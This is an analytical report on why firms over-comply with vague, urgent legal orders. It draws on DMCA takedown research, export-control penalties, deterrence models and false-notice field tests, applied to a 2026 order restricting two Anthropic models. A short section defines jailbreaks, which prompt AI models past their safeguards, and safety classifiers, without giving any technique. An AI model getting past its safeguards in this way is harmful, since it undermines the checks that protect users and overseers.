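# Over-compliance with vague and urgent AI orders

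## Takedown law, export orders and the claim to be tested

Over-compliance means restricting more than a law or order requires to avoid the risk of a penalty. Researchers have studied it mostly among intermediaries, the firms that host, carry or index what other people post, such as platforms, internet providers and search engines. When someone complains that a video infringes copyright, a platform may face a claim for damages if it leaves the video up, but deleting it without checking the complaint carries little legal risk. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells access to an AI model and receives a sudden government order about it.

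On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreign nationals unless it first obtained a licence. Anthropic cut off every user. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company called this the "net effect" of the order, though the order did not cover US citizens. Several things could explain why a restriction on some people became a shutdown for everyone. Takedown law is the obvious place to look for an explanation, because researchers in that field have studied for more than twenty years how firms respond to legal threats.

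### Notice and takedown

Notice and takedown is a legal scheme in which an intermediary keeps its protection from liability by removing content after a complaint. The best-documented version is section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998. Its "safe harbor" protects online services from money damages for their users' copyright infringement. Services that host, cache or link to material must run a takedown system to qualify, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains. Services that only carry traffic can qualify without one, but every service must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

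The process starts when a copyright owner or agent sends the service a signed notice. In it, the sender names the work, gives enough detail for the service to find the material, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also state that the notice is accurate, but only the claim to act for the owner is made under penalty of perjury.

The service then decides what to do before any judge has looked at the complaint. It is formally free to ignore the notice, and the Copyright Office describes responding as always voluntary. But it keeps the safe harbor only if it removes the material "expeditiously", a term with no fixed number of hours. The Copyright Office expects larger services to move faster than small ones.

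After removing material, the service must promptly tell the user who posted it. That user can object formally by sending a counter-notice, which requires more than the original complaint did. The user must swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The service then restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the complainant has sued. So even when the user is plainly in the right, the material stays down for two weeks or more, and anyone who posted anonymously must reveal their identity to get it restored this way.

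Few users contest a removal by filing a counter-notice. In platforms' own reports, counter-notices typically amount to well below 1 per cent of copyright claims, according to Keller and Leerssen's *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020), a review of research on content removal. The review also covers many documented cases of over-removal, a form of over-compliance with takedown law in which platforms remove lawful content along with unlawful content or instead of it. Keller and Leerssen infer from the two findings together that wrongful removals go unchallenged. The low rate alone would not show this, because counter-notices would also be rare if most complaints were sound.

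A service that refuses a notice gives up its legal shield, but it is not liable unless the copyright owner sues and wins. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) puts statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A jury once awarded $1 billion against Cox Communications, an internet provider that kept serving subscribers after music companies had repeatedly reported them for illegal downloads.

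The Supreme Court overturned that result in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but warned that internet providers now have little reason to keep following the DMCA. Suzanne Hengl of Baker Botts read the decision more narrowly, arguing in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* that a platform's response to notices still matters to the Court. Most research on takedown predates the ruling, so it describes firms that had more to fear from refusing takedown requests than they do now.

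### Export licences and the "is informed" letter

US export controls normally work from a list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations and their Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a classification number. An exporter finds the entry that fits the item and checks whether the destination calls for a licence. Items that fall under the regulations but match no entry are classed as EAR99 and usually need no licence (BIS, *What is an ECCN?*).

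The Commerce Department can bypass the list by sending a single firm an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect. The letter to Anthropic relied partly on section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security notify a firm individually when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The firm may apply for a licence, but officials review applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

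Commerce has often used such letters to move faster than its own rule-making. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that they can cover previously uncontrolled items, and that chip companies received some in 2022 before that October's general rule on chip exports to China. Commerce does not publish the letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A recipient unsure about the wording therefore cannot easily look up how earlier recipients read theirs.

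Refusing an export-control order has different consequences from refusing a DMCA takedown notice. Wilfully violating such an order is a crime, as the Department of Justice explained in an unrelated forfeiture case, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in his letter, according to the Miami Herald.

The order could reach people inside the United States because the law treats a release of controlled technology to a foreign person on US soil as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If an Indian citizen on a work visa reads controlled technical data in a California laboratory, the laboratory has exported the data to India. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* applies this rule to technology and source code but not to object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

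Permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, so a firm must know people's immigration status as well as their citizenship to sort them correctly. The same page lists the usual applicants for deemed-export licences: universities, research institutions, and biochemical, medical and computer firms. These organisations generally know who their staff are, but a company with hundreds of millions of users has no personnel files on those users.

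It is also uncertain whether using an AI model over the internet is an export at all, since the user sends a request and gets an answer while the model stays on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Lutnick's letter nevertheless treated remote access as a controlled release. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was then considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked the power. This argument is weaker, since legislators also write bills to confirm powers an agency may already have.

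### Jailbreaks and safety classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of blocked abilities, from non-universal ones, which extract some information in specific circumstances. The company suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic later trained one that stopped a particular jailbreak technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Widening what a classifier blocks can also make it refuse more harmless requests.

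According to Anthropic, the government was worried about the use of Fable 5 to find flaws in software, but its order restricted a class of people. Although a classifier was the tool best suited to the reported worry, it could not have satisfied the order by itself, because it sorts requests by what they ask for, not by whether the user is American or Canadian.

### The claim

The claim is that a firm will make a blanket withdrawal when it receives an order of unclear scope, has little time to respond, and faces penalties only for doing too little. A blanket withdrawal means switching off a whole service or model for all users, although the order concerns only some users or some uses. This would cause collateral harm to people whose use was lawful and was not the order's target. The alternative is targeted compliance, which means restricting only the users, places or functions that the order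 covers.

Each condition should push a firm toward over-compliance. A firm that cannot tell what an order prohibits will avoid even conduct that is probably allowed. A short deadline may leave too little time for the engineering work of sorting users or for the government to answer a question. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes. Penalties are one-sided when the state or a complainant can punish the firm for restricting too little but nobody can punish it for restricting too much.

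That last condition covers only legal penalties and leaves out what a company loses by over-complying. A platform in the takedown research loses almost nothing when it deletes one lawful video, but an AI company that switches off its best model loses sales and its customers' trust. The AI company's motive to over-comply should therefore be weaker, unless the threatened penalty is also much heavier, which it may well be when criminal law backs the order.

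"Unclear scope" also needs separating from two other faults that people have in mind when they call an order vague.

Scope is unclear when the firm cannot tell which users, places or functions the order covers. Lutnick's letter was very broad but fairly clear about which people it covered. It required a licence for release to any "foreign person" wherever located, as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The letter was less clear about which conduct it covered. Customers had built the models into their own software, which might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model without anyone logging in to Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told companies to be ready to block or reroute that kind of access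 until the scope became clearer.

Failing to give reasons is a separate fault. NewsTimes reported that Lutnick cited legal powers but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. A firm can still obey such an order narrowly if it knows whom the order covers, but it cannot easily offer a narrower remedy, such as a better classifier, because it does not know for certain which danger officials have in mind.

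An order may also fail to state a test that ends the restriction once the firm passes it. The June letter explained how to apply for a licence, but it did not give a standard to meet, and the review began from a presumption of denial. The lack of such a test should make a withdrawal last longer, but there is less reason to expect it to make the withdrawal wider.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter containing twelve questions, which is recorded in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked separately for the legal authority, the factual basis for the alleged risk and the criteria for lifting the requirement. They did not ask which users the order covered. If that part was clear, vagueness is a weaker explanation for over-compliance in the case that prompted the claim, and the short deadline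 and the threat of prosecution must explain more of it.

Evidence that firms under the same pressures resist, comply narrowly, or do less than the law requires would count directly against the claim. Cox may be one such firm. Goodwin's law firm summary, *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026), reports that Cox received more than 100,000 notices in two years and that Sony Music argued it closed only 32 accounts in the period at issue. Cox replied that its action on the notices had ended 98 per cent of the infringements they identified. Cox under-complied by Sony's figure but complied narrowly and well by its own. By either figure, the prospect of enormous damages did not lead to anything like a blanket withdrawal.

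Other findings would undercut over-compliance as the explanation for the shutdown. If a firm cannot tell covered users from the rest, switching everything off may be its only lawful option, and then it has not restricted more than the order requires. Fortune reported that Anthropic had no effective way to verify its users' nationality. Officials may also have wanted the whole model offline. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. A firm that does what the issuing official intended has gone further than the order only in its wording.

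Evidence that firms remove too little is also harder to find than evidence that they remove too much. Daphne Keller, who worked on removals at Google for years, notes in a survey of the research for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that many of the studies come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression, and she hopes for more data from the people who ask for removals. The shortage of documented under-removal therefore only weakly supports the claim. The available evidence comes from formal models of a firm's incentives, experiments in which researchers sent false complaints, records of real takedowns (including those under laws with short deadlines), cases where firms withdrew a whole service, and the June 2026 order.

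## Why a firm might block more than the law asks

Richard Craswell and John Calfee worked out that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead a profit-seeking firm to do too much or too little to comply, depending largely on the shape of the penalty. Later scholars credit the result to their *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They had set out the mathematics a year earlier in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission.

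### Not knowing where the line is

One of their examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks into farmers' fields. Running more trains or spending less on spark arresters earns the railway more but starts more fires. The level of risk is x, the railway's gain is B(x) and the expected damage is L(x). At some level, x*, one more unit of risk would add as much damage as gain. If the law sets the limit at x* and everyone knows it, the railway raises its risk to x* and no further.

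Now suppose the railway cannot tell where a court will draw the line. Its expected profit becomes B(x) − p(x) × L(x), where p(x) is the chance that the court finds x too high. Whether the railway does too much or too little depends on the sign of this expression, in which a prime marks a rate of change:

(1 − p(x*)) × L′(x*) − p′(x*) × L(x*)

A positive result means under-compliance and a negative one means over-compliance. The positive part reflects the chance of escaping liability, which weakens the incentive to prevent damage. The negative part reflects a benefit of caution that older models of deterrence left out. A more careful railway pays less if it loses in court, and it is also less likely to lose.

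Suppose each fire does $1,000 of damage, the best level is ten fires a year, and the court is equally likely to set the limit anywhere from five to fifteen. At ten fires, the railway has a 50 per cent chance of paying $10,000, an expected cost of $5,000. Cutting back to nine gives up about $1,000 of profit, but it lowers the chance of liability to 40 per cent and the bill to $9,000, so the expected cost falls to $3,600. The railway cuts back because the $1,400 it saves is more than the profit it loses, even though the court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

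If the court charges only for the fires above its limit, the same cut saves just $450, so the railway does not make it. Instead, the railway goes up to eleven fires, which adds nearly $1,000 in profit and $550 in expected damages. Calfee and Craswell show that under such a rule, uncertainty can produce only under-compliance. The effect of uncertainty depends on how much a firm pays for a slight violation. A large penalty encourages over-compliance, and more so if the firm dislikes risk.

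In this model, over-compliance means being more cautious than is best for society. This differs slightly from restricting more than the law requires, because nobody in the model knows in advance what the law requires.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a rational firm responds to greater uncertainty by slightly raising or lowering its effort. The larger effect is a loss of profit, because the regulator becomes more likely to object whatever the firm does. In a 2017 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they link this loss to enforcement that focuses on larger violations. They think it explains why large companies will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. Their argument counts against the claim about AI orders, since switching off a model is much more than a slight change in effort.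 Vagueness could lead to a shutdown only if the firm faced something closer to a yes-or-no choice.

It also matters whether a law's content is set before or after people act. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. People can usually work out more easily what a rule requires, but a rule may cover harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct.

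The June letter to Anthropic combined a rule with a standard. Its restriction on foreign persons was a very broad rule, which covered a Canadian hospital's security team as well as a hostile intelligence service. The government chose that breadth, so the Canadians' loss does not count as over-compliance by Anthropic. But it was unsettled whether remote use counted as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that merely potential access to a technology does not reveal it, and so is not a release. On that question Anthropic faced a standard, and it could have learned the answer for certain only after acting.

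### Paying for other people's speech

Legal scholars have a separate explanation for over-removal called collateral censorship, in which a private intermediary suppresses other people's speech because it might be held liable for it. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, takes the idea from earlier work by Jack Balkin and Michael Meyerson. Any liability for speech makes some speakers hold back, but Wu's particular concern is that the intermediary suppresses more than the speakers themselves would have.

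Wu traces this to what the poster and the site operator each gain and risk. People post reviews and comments to build a reputation, get back at a bad seller, warn others, or just talk, and the operator gets none of these benefits. The operator may earn advertising revenue, but deleting one comment hardly changes that. The operator also knows less than the poster. Someone who accuses a company of fraud may have seen its accounts, while the operator of the message board has not and has many other posts to judge in little time. The safe course for the operator is therefore to delete every accusation of corporate wrongdoing, including the true ones.

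In principle, the speaker could pay the operator to take the risk. Wu doubts that this often works, because negotiating over individual posts costs too much and a user's promise to cover legal bills is worth little if the user has no money.

Only part of this carries over to AI models. Wu excludes cases where the law makes the intermediary liable in its own right, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was about Anthropic's own product. An AI company also loses income with every paying customer it drops. But the gap between the value of a use and the firm's income from it does carry over. If an engineer prevents a $5,000 loss with a model that costs her employer $20 a month, only the $20 enters the AI company's calculation. A decision that is sensible for the firm can therefore cause collateral harm many times larger than the firm's own loss.

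### The sum for a single user

A firm deciding whether to serve one particular user does face a yes-or-no choice. For choices of that kind, Calfee and Craswell accept the traditional arithmetic of deterrence, in which the firm compares its gain with the expected penalty. Serving the user pays when

m > q × e × F

Here m is the margin the firm earns from the user, q is the chance that the order bars that user, e is the chance that the government detects and punishes a violation, and F is the penalty. The firm keeps serving the user as long as q is below m ÷ (e × F).

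In an invented example, a firm earns a margin of $20 per user and faces a certain penalty of $300,000 for each barred user it serves. The limit is then 20 ÷ 300,000, or 1 barred user in 15,000. The order bars 40 per cent of the firm's users, and the firm's screen admits every lawful user and 1 per cent of the barred ones. Out of 1,000 users, it admits 600 lawful ones and 4 barred ones, so about 1 admitted user in 151 is barred. That is roughly a hundred times the limit, so the firm shuts everyone off. If the government punishes only one violation in 1,000, the limit rises to 1 in 15 and the firm keeps serving the users its screen admits.

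| Screen | Chance of enforcement | Barred users among those served | Expected penalty per user | Decision at a $20 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Certain | 2 in 5 | $120,000 | Withdraw |
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 5 | $120 | Withdraw |
| Misses 1% of barred users | Certain | 1 in 151 | About $1,990 | Withdraw |
| Misses 1% of barred users | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 151 | About $2 | Serve |

When enforcement is certain, even a very good screen would not bring the firm back. The screen would have to miss no more than about 1 barred user in 10,000.

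### What export violations really cost

The penalty invented for the example is close to the real one. The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. The government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so this figure still applied in June. Using it in the example would lower the limit to 1 barred user in about 18,700. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation. A $1 million fine alone would put the limit at 1 in 50,000, and an executive who fears prison is unlikely to weigh that risk against a $20 margin.

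The firm over-complies because the maximum fine is a flat amount, whatever the size of the transaction. If the fine could never exceed twice the transaction, a $20 subscription would expose the firm to a fine of at most $40. Assuming the whole price is profit, the firm would then serve everyone without screening, because a 40 per cent chance of losing $40 is an expected loss of $16, less than the $20 it earns. In Calfee and Craswell's theory, a large penalty for a slight violation encourages over-compliance, and the flat maximum is a clear example.

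Actual fines are often much lower than the maximum. In April 2026 a Californian manufacturer settled 18 violations over the sale of about $400,000 worth of brushes to two Chinese companies on a US export blacklist. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports a penalty of $1.7 million, or about $94,000 per violation, which the Bureau suspended. Earlier that year Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid the statutory maximum of $252 million, but Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* describes this as uncommon in settlements. The Bureau says its guidelines tie penalties to the transaction's value and the circumstances of the violation. A firm that screened carefully and let a few people through by mistake could reasonably hope for leniency, though it could not count on it.

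Enforcement is far from certain for the ordinary exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and sent 455 warning letters in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Civil penalties totaled about $108 million, of which the chip-design software maker Cadence paid $95 million. The other 52 actions averaged around $250,000. These figures exclude undetected violations, so an estimate based on them would overstate the chance of punishment.

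None of this would have reassured Anthropic much, because the commerce secretary had written to the company by name, about two products, and threatened prosecution. The company had also begun keeping customer data from Fable for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, according to its statement on the order, so its own records would have contained some of the evidence of any violation. For a firm in that position, e may be much nearer to 1 than to 1 in 1,000.

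Peters (2026), the Bureau's head of enforcement, called for larger fines in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, telling a House subcommittee that the present ones are too low to deter violators and that his staff's resources are "spread thin". His argument makes sense for smugglers, who mostly expect to escape. But the same maximum applies to a firm that expects to be caught, and a higher fine would lead that firm to over-comply more. The bill described in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) would raise the flat maximum to $1.2 million. If enforcement were certain, that would put the limit in the example at 1 barred user in 60,000.

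A firm can also lose its export privileges. A denial order from the Bureau bars a company from every transaction under the export regulations, and the Bureau can issue a temporary one without hearing the company first. That loss does not grow with each additional user. Suppose the firm serves a million screened users and the government catches one violation in 1,000. About 6,600 of those users are barred, and the government catches six or seven. The fines come to about $2 million against $20 million in margin, so serving the users is still profitable. If the first violation caught also brings a denial order that costs the firm $50 million, the firm loses money. A large firm will almost certainly make at least one mistake that the government catches, so it has a reason for caution that the calculation for a single user leaves out.

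### Vagueness, speed, penalty and missing data

The four suspected causes of a blanket withdrawal have different effects in this model. The starting point is the third row of the table, where the firm withdraws under the 1 per cent screen and certain enforcement.

Vagueness can make a firm block more or less, depending on what is vague. Doubt about whether the order lawfully covers remote use makes the firm more willing to serve, because it might win in court. But even odds of winning only halve the expected penalty, to about $990, and the firm would have to be about 99 per cent sure of winning before serving became profitable. Doubt about who is covered can make the firm less willing to serve. Suppose the wording leaves a 1 in 20 chance that the order includes American employees of foreign-owned companies. If enforcement is certain, the expected penalty for each of them is $15,000, and the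 firm stops serving a group it could very probably serve lawfully. If the chance of enforcement is 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty is $15, and the firm keeps serving them. So doubt about who is covered widens a withdrawal only when the threat of enforcement is already severe. In June most of the legal doubt was about remote use, not about who was covered.

Speed matters because a firm needs time to build a screen. Suppose building one takes three weeks. With enforcement at 1 in 1,000, the firm would serve users through the finished screen, but until then each user would cost it $120 in expected penalties, so it withdraws for three weeks and then returns. A three-week grace period would have prevented the interruption. If the firm expects the order to end in less than three weeks, it may never start building the screen.

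Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days, by Spencer Fane's count. Applying for a licence was unlikely to be quicker, since the Bureau's licence decisions took 62 days on average in 2025. The Bureau also answers questions, and handled more than 35,000 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, but a firm with 90 minutes can hardly wait for a reply about what an order means.

The penalty determines how much error the firm can tolerate. With the 1 per cent screen, serving would not become profitable until the fine fell from $300,000 to about $3,000, or the chance of enforcement fell from certainty to about 1 in 100. A promise not to punish honest mistakes by a firm with a reasonable screen would have the same effect while keeping the maximum fine for smugglers.

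Missing user data has the largest effect of the four. If the firm has reliable records of citizenship and residence, q is zero for every user it knows to be American, and it can serve those users regardless of the penalty or deadline. Without such records it has to guess, which is why Anthropic shut down globally, according to S&P Global (2026).

Such a shutdown is over-compliance only if the law excuses mistakes that a firm makes despite taking care. A firm that kept serving a million users through the 1 per cent screen would break the order thousands of times, so if the law does not excuse those mistakes, the firm has to shut everyone off to comply.

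### Customers, courts and bargaining

The model counts a lost customer as one lost payment, which is too simple because some users leave for a competitor and never return. Suppose one in ten does, and each would have brought in another $500 over the years. The margin at stake then rises from $20 to $70 per user. This matters a lot for the firm's accounts but barely affects its decision, because the expected penalty with the 1 per cent screen and certain enforcement is still almost $2,000.

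Some supporters of intermediary liability expect bad publicity and departing customers to limit over-blocking. Wu replies that users often have little real choice and do not know what a firm has blocked, so market pressure only reduces the problem. His second point is weak for AI models, because users notice when a model is withdrawn. Competitors were also selling other models. Market pressure should therefore restrain a blanket withdrawal better than it restrains the quiet deletion of a post. It restrains withdrawal most when enforcement is unlikely, because the firm's expected losses from withdrawing the model and from keeping it are then close enough for customers to change the decision.

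A firm may have reason to block business customers too, even though a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars justifies more risk than a subscription. Once a transaction is worth more than about $187,000, the fine rises with its value, because twice that value exceeds the flat amount. A large customer is also more likely to include someone the order bars. If 5 per cent of working people are foreign nationals under the order, a team of 50 drawn at random has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. The firm would need to know about its customers' employees as well as its customers.

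A firm can also treat groups of users differently. It could keep serving any group in which barred users are rare enough, such as government offices that check their own staff. Strictly, then, the model predicts that a firm will stop serving only groups that, as far as the firm can tell, might contain too many barred users. A firm that drops people it could easily have identified as lawful users must have some other reason.

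A firm can also challenge an order in court while obeying it. It can switch the model off and ask the court to end its losses, without risking a penalty. A firm that doubts an order's legality may therefore look exactly like one that accepts it. Others can sue as well, but even a quick lawsuit comes too late to help a firm that must decide the same evening. Legion Legaltech filed a case against the June order on 23 June, 11 days after Lutnick's letter. It argued, among other things, that the models are informational materials, which US sanctions law protects.

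Finally, a firm might withdraw everything to put pressure on the government. A restriction that also cuts off American companies brings many more complaints to Congress than one that hurts only foreigners, and those complaints reach officials who can lift it. Or a firm may do more than officials asked because it needs their goodwill for its next model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose makers stay outside the government's voluntary testing scheme. A firm that expects to deal with the same officials again has more at stake than the fine for violating one order.

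Anthropic and the government did bargain in June. In its letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Commerce Department recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 again without a licence. But two sides can negotiate over a shutdown that neither planned as a tactic. Better evidence of a tactic would be a firm that left a working screen unused, or one that stayed offline for users it already knew to be lawful. The order of events in June cannot show whether the shutdown was a tactic, because the government eased the restriction before any screen for the general public was in use.

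## Tests with false takedown notices

The simplest way to test for over-removal is to post something plainly lawful, send the host a false complaint about it and see whether the host takes it down. Researchers then know beforehand that any removal is wrong, whereas with real complaints they have to judge which removals were wrong.

### Ten Dutch providers

Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group in Amsterdam, ran such a test on ten Dutch internet providers in the summer of 2004. On a web page hosted by each provider, it posted an 1871 text about democracy by Multatuli, one of the country's most famous authors. The opening line gave the date, and a line at the end said the work was in the public domain. A few weeks later, the group wrote to each provider from a Hotmail address, posing as the legal adviser to a fictitious "E.D. Dekkers society". The supposed adviser claimed the copyright and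 warned that European law made the provider liable if it did not act immediately.

*The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) reports that seven of the ten providers removed the page. Yourhosting did so in under three hours, telling the complainant that it normally required written proof but was making an exception. Wanadoo gave its customer 24 hours, forgot about the matter, and deleted the page when a second complaint arrived ten days later. Without being asked, iFast sent the complainant its customer's home address, telephone number and private email address. It removed the page once the complainant threatened legal action.

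Three providers left the page up, but only XS4ALL showed any sign of having read it. Its lawyer replied that the author had died in 1887 and the copyright had expired. UPC distrusted the Hotmail address and asked for proof that the society existed. Freeler never dealt with the complaint, which may be why its page stayed up. Nas had worked for XS4ALL until 2002 and still sat on its advisory board, though she writes that it was tested in the same way as the others.

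The figure of seven in ten applies to customers who do not defend themselves. Bits of Freedom kept its invented customers silent because it wanted to see what providers did when they had to decide alone. The result might have been different at LaDot if a real customer had replied, since LaDot asked for evidence of permission and removed the page three days later. LaDot had told the complainant to go to the police or a court if the customer claimed to have permission, because it could not judge copyright disputes itself.

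Three of the providers used nearly identical questionnaires for copyright complaints. Complainants had to identify themselves, describe the infringement, supply any proof and agree to cover the provider's liability for acting on the request. Bits of Freedom filled it in with a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, and added no new argument. XS4ALL rejected the claim, but Planet Internet and Demon told their customers to take the page down. The questionnaire could work as a safeguard only if somebody checked the answers, and the complainant's promise to cover the provider's liability even made removal look safer.

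### Mill's "On Liberty" and the sworn statement

A year earlier, three researchers at Oxford had run a smaller test to compare European and American law. *How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace* (Ahlert, Marsden and Yung, 2004) describes how they posted part of the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* with one British and one American provider. In that chapter, Mill defends freedom of the press. The complaint came from the supposed chairman of a "John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation", which did not exist (Ahlert, 2004, *How Liberty was lost on the internet*).

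According to Nas, the British provider removed the page within 24 hours. The American provider replied with detailed questions and insisted on the wording that the DMCA requires, including a statement of good faith and a declaration under penalty of perjury. European law had no equivalent of that declaration.

The researchers then stopped because continuing would have meant lying under penalty of perjury, as Ahlert explained in *more on copyright takedown experiment* (2004), a post to a mailing list. He added that the American provider had followed a standard procedure without looking at the page. It might therefore have removed the Mill text too if the complainant had been willing to swear falsely.

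The contrast suggests that a formal requirement can protect lawful content even when the provider is no more careful. The sworn statement puts some of the risk on the complainant, who knows whether the claim is false and may drop it before the provider has to judge it. The Dutch questionnaires also asked for details, but complainants faced no comparable risk for lying on them.

However, the oath covers only the claim to act for the copyright owner, so it deters impostors much more than real owners who exaggerate. Ahlert mentions Diebold, a voting machine maker that had just lost a US case over false copyright claims it had sent to silence its critics.

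A comparison of two providers cannot prove that the law made the difference. The firms may have differed in their staff, their habits or their experience with complaints. Providers varied even under a single law in the Dutch test, where UPC demanded verification much as the American firm did. If every provider, British or American, had the Dutch providers' 70 per cent chance of removing the page, the British firm would remove it and the American firm would keep it 21 per cent of the time, even if the law had no effect. A convincing test would need many providers in each country, or complaints to the same providers with and without an oath.

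### Flawed notices in India

In April 2011 India introduced rules that gave intermediaries 36 hours to disable unlawful content after a complaint. The rules covered far more than copyright claims like those used in Oxford and Amsterdam. They prohibited "disparaging" and "grossly harmful" material, among other things, without defining either term. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent deliberately defective notices to seven prominent search engines and hosts, whose names he withheld. Six of them over-complied. The results for four of the firms were as follows.

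| Firm | Target of the notice | What disappeared | The firm's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a search engine | The home pages of three websites about gambling | Every page of the three sites, more than 2,000 each | The rules do not apply to search engines |
| B, a news site | One reader's comment on the campaign for a new state of Telangana | All 15 comments under the article | None |
| C, a news site | One reader's comment in favour of legal sports betting | That comment and the seven below it, out of 22 | It had "initiated appropriate action" |
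| D, a web portal | The same three websites as in A's notice | Every page of the three sites | The complainant had not shown how he was affected |

The notices to A and D did not identify any page as unlawful or describe any injury. One of the three websites only published papers on the mathematics of gambling. The other two offered gambling but also had separate sections for games of skill without prize money, such as chess.

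These removals come closer to a blanket withdrawal than anything in the Dutch or Oxford tests, because the firms took down lawful material that nobody had complained about. The notices to B and C each pointed to a single comment, so an unclear request cannot explain what those firms did. But the law was unclear, and a firm that could not tell whether one comment was "disparaging" could not be sure about the comments next to it either. Dara blames this uncertainty, together with a shortage of legal staff. Deleting a whole thread also takes less work than reading it, however, and his test cannot separate the two explanations because every firm was under the same rules and none received a sound notice for comparison.

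The short deadline does not fully explain the excessive removals. The search engine replied after 120 hours and C also missed the 36-hour limit, but both still removed more than they had to.

C was much more careful with its own journalism. Dara's notice also complained that one of C's news articles was disparaging. C refused to remove it, replying that the article was lawful and expressed views on a public issue. Dara concludes that firms save their legal effort for content with commercial value. The comparison is imperfect, because the takedown rules did not cover a firm's own articles, and Dara later thought this part of the test was a mistake.

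The count of six may be slightly too high, because D may have outsourced its search engine to another firm in the sample. If so, the links vanished from D's results because the other firm complied, and D's refusal was real. Dara did the work on a Google Policy Fellowship, and Google has an interest in lighter liability for search engines and hosts.

All three field tests give good evidence that the false complaints caused the removals. The Dutch pages, for example, had been online for weeks before the complaints arrived. But the tests covered only 19 firms in total, and the latest is from 2011. Providers now use software to process many complaints, so the old removal rates may no longer apply. The testers also sent no valid complaints, so they could not measure how often firms wrongly leave unlawful material up.

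### Users who do not object

Dara wrote to the three websites that the search engine had dropped, and one answered. It had not heard about the complaint before or after the removal, and it asked whether Indian law gave it any way to get back into the results. A user who doesn't know about a complaint cannot correct the firm's mistake.

Objections from users give firms facts they lack, such as proof of permission, and make careless removals cost them money. Suppose half of all complaints are false, checking a complaint properly costs a firm $10, and handling an objection to a wrongful removal costs it $30 in staff time. If every wronged user objects, removing content without checking costs the firm an average of $15 per complaint, so checking is cheaper. If only a third object, the average falls to $5, and removing without checking is cheaper.

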